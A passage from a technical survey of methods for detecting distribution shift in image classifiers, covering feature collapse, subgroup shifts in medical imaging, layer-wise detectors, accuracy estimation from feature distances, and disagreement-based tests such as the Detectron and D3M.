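| Before | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | −0.3, 0.1 |
| After brightening by 0.3 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 | −0.3, 0.1 |

If each pixel varies by less than 0.3 across the reference set, its old and new values do not overlap, so the KS statistic is 1 at every pixel. The true KS distance for both features is zero.

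The same counting applies to real networks, which are nonlinear, as long as the changes to the image are small. ResNet-18 turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, so around almost any image there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change has practically no effect on h(x). Many of these directions are patterns of noise that no camera would produce. Reducing the features with PCA before the test adds more hidden directions.

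The layer's input still contains evidence of the shift. Cook and colleagues measured the share of the input's length that lies outside the null space. In the example, this share falls from 0.32 to 0.18 when the pixels brighten. They added the measure to the training of small classifiers and used it to detect CIFAR-10 classes they had left out. It did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than nearest-neighbour distance.

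### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar images onto the feature vectors of familiar ones. Later papers trace the term to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), feature collapse happens because a classifier can learn to discard much of its input, keeping only what helped it classify the training data.

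Neural collapse involves only training images, whose features converge on their class means. The features of unfamiliar images can still lie far from every class mean. A network can also remove the effect of a brightness change from its features even if its classes are loosely spread.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows feature collapse in two dimensions. The researchers trained a network to separate two clouds of points, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and mapped one point from an area with no training data to the same place as one of the classes.

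They also tested two methods that estimate uncertainty from distances between features. Both networks classified nearly 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but at distinguishing those images from photos of house numbers, one had an AUROC of 0.498, which is chance, and the other had 0.876. With a constraint on the features, both reached about 0.96. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, which may account for some of the improvement. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the training objective of these methods, which ordinary classifiers do not use.

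The constraint requires, for any two images x and x′,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′),

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The left side prevents collapse, because images that differ must have different features. The right side keeps similar images close together. However, d cannot be the ordinary pixel distance over all possible images, because no continuous map can give every list of 3,072 values its own list of 512. It has to be a distance that counts meaningful differences, so a change that the designer considers meaningless, such as brightness, may remain hidden.

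*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a partial check for feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones. An engineer who has some unfamiliar images can fit a probability density to the features of familiar images, then compare its values for the two groups. If the values do not overlap, those unfamiliar images have not collapsed onto familiar ones. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, since different feature vectors can have the same density.

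### Why an invisible shift can matter

If h(x) does not change, neither do the classifier's predictions and probabilities. A slightly brighter sign also keeps its label, so accuracy stays the same. An operator may still want to know about the change, because it can grow. If the three pixels in the example brighten by 0.6 instead of 0.3, the second exceeds the maximum of 1, and the camera records 0.8, 1 and 1. The features then change to −0.2 and 0. A pixel monitor could have detected the fault when the increase was only 0.3 and still harmless.

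A hidden shift can also cause problems when the network is next retrained. Suppose most recent photographs of no-parking signs come from cars with the brighter camera. A new network trained on these photographs could learn to use brightness as evidence of a no-parking sign, even though the old network ignored brightness.

A change in who the images show can do harm immediately. Suppose a diagnostic network is right for 95% of women and 85% of men, and the share of women among a hospital's patients falls from 50% to 20%. Overall accuracy drops only from 90% to 87%, but the hospital now uses the network mostly on men, for whom it is less accurate. If the features of women and men have the same distribution, no test on those features can detect the change.

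In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) studied subgroup shifts in tissue slides and retinal photographs. They point out that such a shift at the very least invalidates the original performance claims, which described a different mix of patients. They concluded that tests based on a domain classifier could be particularly useful for monitoring systems already in use.

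### Subgroup shifts in chest X-rays

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* measures how often tests on different representations detect a change in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. Tests on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected fewer than 5% of these shifts, about the rate expected from false alarms alone.

The researchers then ran MMD on features from several 50-layer ResNets. The pneumonia network's own features did poorly, as did those of a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. On one dataset, MMD could not detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% with either set of features, even in large samples. Using features from self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, it detected 85% of the shifts on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000.

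SimCLR trains a self-supervised encoder by making two altered copies of each image and training the network to give them similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of different images apart. To tell thousands of images apart, the network needs many details that a pneumonia classifier can ignore. An encoder trained only on everyday ImageNet photographs sometimes even did better than one trained on medical images. But the altered copies usually differ in cropping and colour, so the encoder learns to discount those changes and can miss shifts that involve them.

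The task network's features were useful for detecting some shifts. When the researchers changed the mix of scanners in a mammography dataset, every feature test except the one on an untrained network detected at least 80% of the shifts with 250 examinations, while the output test detected 25%. This may be because a scanner alters the textures the network uses to judge breast density, whereas a patient's sex is of little use in classifying pneumonia.

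When the proportion of patients with the disease changed, the ranking reversed. The output test did best, and feature tests detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. These figures are all detection rates, so they don't measure which shifts led to more wrong diagnoses.

### What earlier layers retain

An operator who has only the task network can measure distances in one of its earlier layers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mapped the representations of clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs at several layers of a vision transformer. The corrupted images largely overlapped with the clean ones in the last layer, but at layers 4 and 7 they lay further from the clean ones and clustered by type of corruption.

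One detector represents each layer's output with a few active features out of 2,048, compares these with the average for the predicted class, and averages the similarity over layers. On every dataset, using several layers gave a higher AUROC than using only the last. The best single layer depended on the shift. Corrupted photographs and close-ups of textures were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while objects from new classes and artistic renditions of familiar classes were easiest to detect in the last layer.

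On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Karmacharya and colleagues' method was only slightly better than existing methods at detecting unfamiliar content, with an average AUROC of 0.896 against 0.893 for the best competitor. Using more layers does not always improve detection, since one competing method did worse in some cases when the researchers gave it the intermediate layers.

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* compares ten layers of a ResNet50 that classifies satellite images of Europe by land use. In ten of its experiments, the researchers left one class out of training and tried to detect images of that class. In another, they trained the network on the western half of the map and tried to detect images from the eastern half. The table gives false-positive rates at a 95% true-positive rate, so lower is better.

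| Layer, out of 217 | Motorways left out | East against west | Average of 11 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first convolution) | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 48 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 139 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 211 (last convolution) | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The last convolution did far worse on the geographical shift than on the missing class, as one would expect if training removes differences between western and eastern fields because both have the same label. The first convolution was poor at detecting motorways, probably because it responds only to small patterns that also occur in other scenes.

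On a second dataset, where the task was to outline damaged buildings, the last convolution averaged 0.81 and the best layer, an early one, averaged 0.32. In both cases the researchers had to know the shifted images to find the best layer. They didn't have that information for a third dataset, so they used a middle layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the best combinations of layers were similar for the same reference dataset but differed greatly between datasets, so layers chosen for traffic signs may not suit X-rays.

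Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose a layer using only familiar, labelled images. For each layer, they calculate the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes and the accuracy of assigning each image to the nearest class mean. They treat a share above 0.2 as a sign that the features have not collapsed, and choose the most accurate layer above that threshold.

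In a 16-layer network trained on handwritten digits, using the layer chosen by this rule raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from 0.93 to 1.0. A ResNet-18 already scored 0.99 at its last layer and gained nothing. The rule uses neural collapse as a proxy for feature collapse, so it can't guarantee that the chosen layer retains information about a particular change, such as a new camera.

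### Activation graphs

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) compares shift tests on a network's internal activity with tests on its softmax probabilities. For each image, the method multiplies the weight of every connection in a fully connected layer by that connection's input value. It then measures how far the resulting table is from the average table for each class. With ten classes, each image yields ten distances, which go into KS tests with a Bonferroni correction.

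The method is closer to an ordinary feature distance than it sounds. If the layer has inputs aᵢ, with class averages mᵢ and weights Wⱼᵢ, the squared distance is

Σᵢ (aᵢ − mᵢ)² Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ².

For the last layer, the inputs are the entries of h(x), so this is a distance from h(x) to a class mean that gives more weight to features with strong connections to the output.

With 100 images, the method detected an average of 41% of shifts across datasets and across noise, blur and geometric changes, compared with 25% for softmax. When the strongest blur affected half of the handwritten digits, the method detected the shift 92% of the time, compared with 5% for softmax. These results are evidence that the penultimate layer can retain changes that the output hides.

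Going back two more layers raised the average detection rate from 52% to 56% on digits and from 45% to 54% on pictures of clothing, where softmax scored 46%. As Arnal and colleagues expected, the method did not improve detection of label shift, because the output already contains most of the network's information about it.

Testing the ten distances and the ten softmax probabilities together helped little. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the stricter Bonferroni correction, but with 100 images, going from ten tests to twenty raises the critical KS gap only from 0.245 to 0.259. It seems more likely that the tests on distances and the tests on probabilities mostly detected the same shifts.

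### A density model of traffic signs

Gasimov's bachelor's thesis, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (2026), offers a possible counterexample to the claim that features work better than pixels. Gasimov trained two versions of Glow, the density model described earlier, on traffic signs. One modelled only the pixels, and the other modelled the pixels together with the feature maps from a classifier's first convolutional layer. The task was to detect individual images containing faint digital noise designed to mislead the classifier. Six classifiers and three kinds of noise gave 18 comparisons for each set of signs.

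| Signs | Pixels alone better | Pixels and features better | Mean AUROC, pixels alone | Mean AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18 | 0 | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| US | 3 | 15 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Slovenian | 3 | 15 | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| Synthetic | 9 | 9 | 0.974 | 0.984 |

Adding first-layer features to pixels helped in 39 of the 72 comparisons, and clearly helped for the Slovenian signs, so the results do not support the thesis's conclusion that pixels alone are strictly superior. The averages for synthetic signs are weak evidence, because a single score of 0.735 accounts for the pixel model's lower average.

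Two other results are stronger evidence for using pixels. The pixel model had a higher AUROC than a Mahalanobis distance in feature space in 65 of the 72 comparisons. Detection also became worse when Gasimov replaced the first-layer maps with maps from the middle or end of the network. His explanation is that noise that misleads the classifier gives an image the deep features of the wrong class, so those features look normal. The noise is still present in the pixels and the first layer.

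For faint noise spread over the whole image, low-level information worked best, whether from pixels alone or from pixels and the first layer. The thesis did not test fog, new kinds of sign or changes in the class mix. It also compared a trained density model with the Mahalanobis distance, which is much less flexible, so the method changed along with the input.

The pixel-only model runs faster than the joint model. For US signs and a ResNet-18, classifying an image took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding the pixel model raised this to 0.92 milliseconds, and adding the joint model raised it to 10.98.

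### Two checks and their false alarms

Each representation hides different shifts, so an operator can run one check on h(x) and another on pixels or an early layer. The medical study's results support combining representations, though its detector pairs the network's outputs with self-supervised features. For a two-class diagnosis, the detector produces three p-values and, after the Bonferroni correction, signals a shift if any of them falls below 0.017. With 1,000 images, it detected nearly every kind of shift over 80% of the time, while each test alone failed on at least one kind. False alarms stayed near 5% on most datasets but were somewhat more frequent for mammograms.

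Two tests can also help to identify a shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* describes the steps after an alarm:

1. Estimate the new class proportions from the network's outputs.
2. Resample the reference set to match them.
3. Compare the encoder's features again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the shift to the class proportions.
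4. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Test the outputs again to check whether the proportions changed too.

With 1,000 images, this method correctly identified 95% of shifts in class proportions and 85% of mixed shifts. The type of shift matters because adjusting the output probabilities can correct for a new disease rate, but can make them much worse if the cause is a new scanner.

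Running two checks at the 5% level can raise the false-alarm rate to 10%, so each check should use a 2.5% level to keep the overall rate at 5% or below. Halving the level reduces power only slightly. KS tests on 512 features need only about 7% more images to keep the same critical gap.

Alarms that correctly detect harmless changes are the larger problem. A pixel check may raise an alarm at every sunset, and correcting for multiple tests won't prevent this because the images really have changed. The operator can use separate reference sets for day and night, or a closeness test with a tolerance. If only the pixel check raises an alarm, the operator can inspect the camera and keep some of the images for the next retraining. When the feature check raises an alarm, it is worth labeling a sample of recent images to measure accuracy directly.

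## Does a large distance mean that the classifier is wrong?

An operator could avoid most labelling if the distance alone showed how many predictions were wrong.

### Errors on ordinary images

Gogulapati tested a feature distance on single CIFAR-10 images with no shift at all. The method rescales each of the 512 features by its mean and standard deviation over correctly classified held-out images. If u(x) is the rescaled feature vector and c_k is its average for class k, the score is the distance to the centre of the predicted class ŷ:

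d(x) = √(‖u(x) − c_ŷ‖² / 512).

Misclassified images lay further from the centre on average (0.71) than correctly classified ones (0.56). But the network's confidence was better than distance at identifying errors. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones, and how many of the 708 errors on the 10,000 test images remain when a system accepts only the predictions rated most reliable.

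| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in the most trusted 5,000 | Errors in the most trusted 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.923 | 8 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

A random half of the test set would contain about 354 errors, so the distance is informative. Yet adding it to the other two scores made the ranking worse, which is surprising because the combination could have given it a weight of zero. Gogulapati combined the scores by logistic regression, which is fitted to produce accurate error probabilities rather than the best ranking. Gogulapati suggests, but has not tested, that thousands of predictions have a confidence close to 1, where tiny differences still affect the ranking, and that the distance term scrambles their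 order. The table is consistent with this, since most of the worsening is in the most trusted half.

A weaker ranking also makes it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate of accepted predictions below 5%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 labelled images for calibration, the entropy rule accepted 84.8% of the test images and the distance rule 62.0%. With 250 calibration images, no distance threshold met the target, while the entropy rule still accepted 70.8%.

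These results come from one training run of one network on one dataset. The distance was simple and ignored correlations between features, so a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance might do better.

### Images of unfamiliar classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared about twenty scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, on four training sets. They used a vision transformer and VGG-13, a convolutional network with 13 layers of weights. For both networks, confidence scores were again the best at detecting errors on images from the training distribution.

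They then sorted collections of foreign images into near, middle and far groups by distance in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. On VGG-13, scores based on the size of the logits did well for near images. For the middle and far groups, the leading scores used the angle between an image's features and those typical of its class, the distance to the decision boundary, or the similarity to neighbouring training images. These scores are all geometric, but none is a plain distance to a class centre. On the transformer, the angle to a typical class vector was less useful, and scores based on gradients or reconstruction error did better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to weaker neural collapse in the transformer.

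Projecting the features onto their main PCA directions improved several detectors. On VGG-13, it helped the neighbour-based score with the middle group, perhaps because it removed variation unrelated to the classes.

The results reverse between familiar and foreign images partly because the two tests measure different things. The study treats every foreign image as belonging to none of the known classes, so every prediction on one is wrong, and detecting an unfamiliar image is the same as detecting an error. This comparison also leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes, so it shows only that geometry is better at detecting unfamiliar objects. In fog, a sign classifier still sees familiar classes and gets only some of them wrong, so the result may not apply there.

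### Familiar classes from a new source

The aerial photographs of Almansour and Tonguz come closer to that situation because their two collections share the same classes. ResNet-18 was about 14 percentage points less accurate on the second collection, UCMerced. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.724 for softmax confidence.

That comparison measures only how well each score separates the two collections. A score that separated them perfectly would still be poor at detecting errors, because the network classified about five in six of the UCMerced photographs correctly.

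The Cramér-von Mises test had a high detection rate with a window of 16 photographs, while the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, needed a larger window. These rates measure how often each test detected the change, not how often it detected a loss of accuracy.

Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks and tested each on UCMerced and on a third collection, AID. The losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

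| Network | Loss on UCMerced | Loss on AID |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 7.4 | 4.6 |

All three networks received the same photographs, so a pixel distance would be the same for each. Yet ResNet-18 lost about twice as much accuracy as the transformer. An engineer would have to calibrate the pixel distance separately for every network to predict its drop in accuracy.

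There is also evidence that distance can help find errors among familiar classes. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) discarded a prediction if the image had too few close neighbours in the classifier's training set. They measured closeness with a separate network, DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million unlabelled images. Without this filter, a transformer classifier was right on 69.6% of ImageNet-V2 images. The filter achieved 45% of the largest possible gain in accuracy, averaged over different shares of accepted images. With embeddings from MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet labels, the filter achieved only 19%.

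So the choice of embedding can matter as much as the choice of score. But Kazanskii and Kasianov present their comparison with standard detectors as a diagnostic rather than a benchmark, so it is still unclear whether this distance finds errors better than the classifier's own confidence does.

### Distance and accuracy over whole datasets

Averaging over many images can reveal a trend that noise hides in single images. In *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019) looked for such a trend in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. They trained two small convolutional networks to recognise tumours on slides from one type of scanner, then tested them on slides from two other types.

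Stacke and colleagues' measure, representation shift, is a Wasserstein distance for each filter, averaged over the filters. They calculated it on the last convolutional layer. Nisar and colleagues later used the same kind of feature distance on kidney tissue.

The simpler network's accuracy fell from 88.0% on the original scanner to 78.4% on one new scanner and 51.2% on the other. When Stacke and colleagues trained it with strong random colour changes, its accuracy was 87.2% on the original scanner and 82.3% and 80.2% on the new ones. The representation shift was also smaller. Across all their training methods, accuracy was lower when the shift was larger, but the same shift could occur with different accuracies. Stacke and colleagues attribute this variation to the fully connected layers that come after the measured filters.

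Part of the correlation may also come from differences between networks. Each training method produced a different network, and the networks' filter outputs may differ in scale, which affects the Wasserstein distance. An operator monitors one fixed network, for which the correlation could be stronger or weaker.

### Predicting accuracy from a distance

If distance and accuracy are related, it should be possible to fit a curve and read the accuracy from it. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, did this with the Fréchet distance between penultimate features, which compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

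FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

One study tested a network trained on MNIST digits on 3,000 altered copies of the labelled test set. Each copy had new backgrounds cut from everyday photographs and a random combination of three changes, such as rotation or altered brightness. Because the labels were known, the network's accuracy could be calculated on every copy. Accuracy tended to fall as the Fréchet distance rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. The correlation was about the same for a second network, trained on photographs of objects in twelve classes.

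They then applied the fitted lines to real datasets. The table compares the results with a much simpler estimate, the share of predictions with a confidence above 0.7. All figures are percentages.

| Real dataset | True accuracy | Estimate from distance | Estimate from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 10.1 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
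| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 93.3 |

Distance gave the better estimate for both sets of digits, while confidence was almost exact for Caltech. But the confidence estimate depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the estimate would have been 87.7% for Caltech and 78.6% for Pascal.

For USPS and Caltech, the accuracy estimates based on distance were about 14 points too low, because the features had moved further relative to the accuracy lost than they did under the artificial changes used for the fit. Similarly, a curve fitted on fog and frost for the traffic-sign monitor produced false rejections under blur. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) reports the same pattern with more detailed summaries of the features. Its typical error was as low as 1.3 percentage points on artificially altered CIFAR-10 images, but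 always above 7 on real ones. The likely reason it gives is that the artificial test sets still resembled those used for fitting.

Several later methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence instead of a distance. *CAME* (2023) describes two of them. One predicts the loss of accuracy from the difference in average confidence between the old and new images. The other, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled validation images to set a confidence threshold instead of fixing it at a value such as 0.7. If validation accuracy is 93%, the threshold is the confidence that 93% of validation images exceed. If 80% of the new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. This works as long as the shift does not make the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

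An operator may only need a warning that accuracy has dropped, not an estimate of it. *Suitability Filter* (2025) therefore uses a statistical test of whether performance is worse on the unlabelled data than on a labelled test set.

### Two hospitals with large shifts

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a clear case in which distance failed to predict loss of performance. Their model embeds a tissue image with a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, and classifies it by whether that embedding is closer to the embedding of a text description of tumour or of normal tissue.

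They took three of the Camelyon17 hospitals as the reference and drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the other two. They measured the distances, apparently on the image embeddings, and divided each by the average distance for batches from the reference hospitals.

| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance, relative to reference batches | about 25 times | about 25 times |
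| Mahalanobis distance, relative to reference batches | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC for tumours | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every distance indicated a large shift at both the fourth and fifth hospitals, but the model performed worse only at the fourth. Images from the fifth hospital were twice as far from the reference images as those from the fourth by Mahalanobis distance, yet the model performed slightly better on them than on the reference images.

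Guan and Zhou's confidence measure did go in the right direction. If p_i is the predicted probability of a tumour in image i, the measure is

(2/n) Σ |p_i − 0.5|,

which is 0 when every prediction is a toss-up and 1 when every prediction is certain. The evidence for it is thinner than 40 batches suggest, because batches from one hospital share a scanner and a staining process, so there are really only two cases. The sizes also don't match. A small fall in confidence went with a large fall in AUROC, and a larger rise in confidence with only a small gain.

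### How far the images move and where they go

A large distance does not necessarily mean that the classifier is wrong, because it measures how far the distribution has moved, and the change in accuracy depends on where it has moved. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of its reference images wrong, and a shift replaces a random 30% of the images with others whose features lie in a new region. If the classifier gets 40% of the new images wrong, the overall error rate rises to 13.4%. If it gets 1% of them wrong, the rate falls to 1.7%. The total variation distance is 0.3 in both cases, so the error bound from the earlier section rules out only an increase of more than 30 percentage points.

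Distance tracks error well when the shift is of one known kind that varies in strength, and someone has already measured the accuracy at several strengths. For example, as fog gets thicker, the features move further in roughly the same direction and the classifier makes more mistakes. Distance is also a good indicator of error when the new images show objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes.

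The relationship between distance and accuracy weakens when several kinds of change occur together, as they usually do outside the laboratory. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, studied images from a camera in a Swiss lake. A small convolutional network classified 92% of its test images correctly but only 77% of images from ten other days, although the camera, depth and location were the same. Both the mix of species and their appearance had changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the change in appearance, and it affected some classes strongly and others hardly at all. A single distance computed from all of a day's images reflects both changes. If an easily recognised species became much more common, the distance could be large while accuracy stayed the same or rose.

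A large distance also does not indicate errors when a shift moves the images from one region where the classifier is right to another, as with the rotated objects in *Failing Loudly*. Confidence scores can have the same problem. In *When to Trust a PFN*, two confidence scores responded to shifts that barely reduced accuracy, as did the Mahalanobis distance, MMD and a nearest-neighbour distance.

### Tests based on disagreement

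Another approach is to ask whether the training data really determine the classifier's answers on the new images. If a second classifier can match the first on familiar images and still contradict it on the new ones, the training data give little reason to trust either of them there. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called the Detectron:

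1. Train a copy of the classifier to stay correct on the training images but to contradict the original on the images in the window.
2. Set aside the window images on which it succeeds, and train another copy on the rest. Use up to five copies.
3. Record the share of the window on which any copy contradicts the original.
4. Do the same for 100 windows of unshifted images, and raise an alarm if the share for the new window is above their 95th percentile.

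On a window image that the original assigns to class k, the copy minimises

−[1/(N − 1)] Σ_{c≠k} log ŷ_c,

where N is the number of classes and ŷ_c is the copy's probability for class c. This pushes probability away from class k and spreads it over the others. Each window image has a weight of only 1/(m + 1), where m is the window size. Contradicting the original on an entire window of 50 images therefore counts for 50/51, less than getting one more training image right. On familiar images, the copy should find it hard to disagree without losing accuracy.

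Ginsberg and colleagues compared the test with distance-based methods on CIFAR-10.1 and on Camelyon17 slides from a new hospital, two shifts that reduce accuracy. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its Detectron results are for the version that compares the entropy of the copies' averaged predictions, which usually did slightly better than the version that counts disagreements.

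| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Detectron | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

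On CIFAR-10.1, the Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance. An ordinary ensemble of separately trained classifiers, which were not trained to disagree, nearly matched the Detectron with 10 or 20 images. On Camelyon17, training the classifiers to disagree made a large difference.

There is some direct evidence that disagreement locates errors. As Ginsberg and colleagues added more copies, the original classifier became more accurate on the images where no copy disagreed with it, so the copies had tended to disagree where it was wrong. But they proved only that enough extra disagreement implies a shift, and they tested only harmful shifts, so their results don't show that harmless ones would go undetected. A copy can also disagree with the original classifier when the original is right.

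The Detectron also needs the training data and new training runs for every window. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both with a method called D3M. The classifier's final layer outputs a probability distribution over the scores instead of one fixed set. For each window, D3M draws many sets of labels from this distribution, measures how often each set differs from the classifier's usual predictions, and keeps the highest rate. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for unshifted windows.

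Nguyen and colleagues tested a harmless shift using hospital records rather than images. They trained a model to predict deaths on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years. The model's performance hardly changed, and their method, D3M, raised few alarms, fewer than the methods they compared it with. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, the model's performance dropped and D3M detected it.

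With 50 images, D3M detected the shift on CIFAR-10.1 in 74% of windows and on Camelyon17 in 99%. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%, so the comparison favours D3M. They list the Detectron version that counts disagreements, which reached 83% on CIFAR-10.1, but omit the entropy version, which reached 92%. D3M's results also varied more between training runs.

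D3M resembles a confidence score. A label drawn at random differs from the predicted class more often when that class has a lower probability, so the disagreement rate rises as confidence falls. D3M also depends on the image only through the features that enter the final layer. If a network gives signs banning lorries and signs banning buses the same feature vector, as in the earlier example, D3M would draw its labels from the same distribution for both and miss the rise in errors. The Detectron retrains the earlier layers as well, so its copies could learn to tell the two signs apart.
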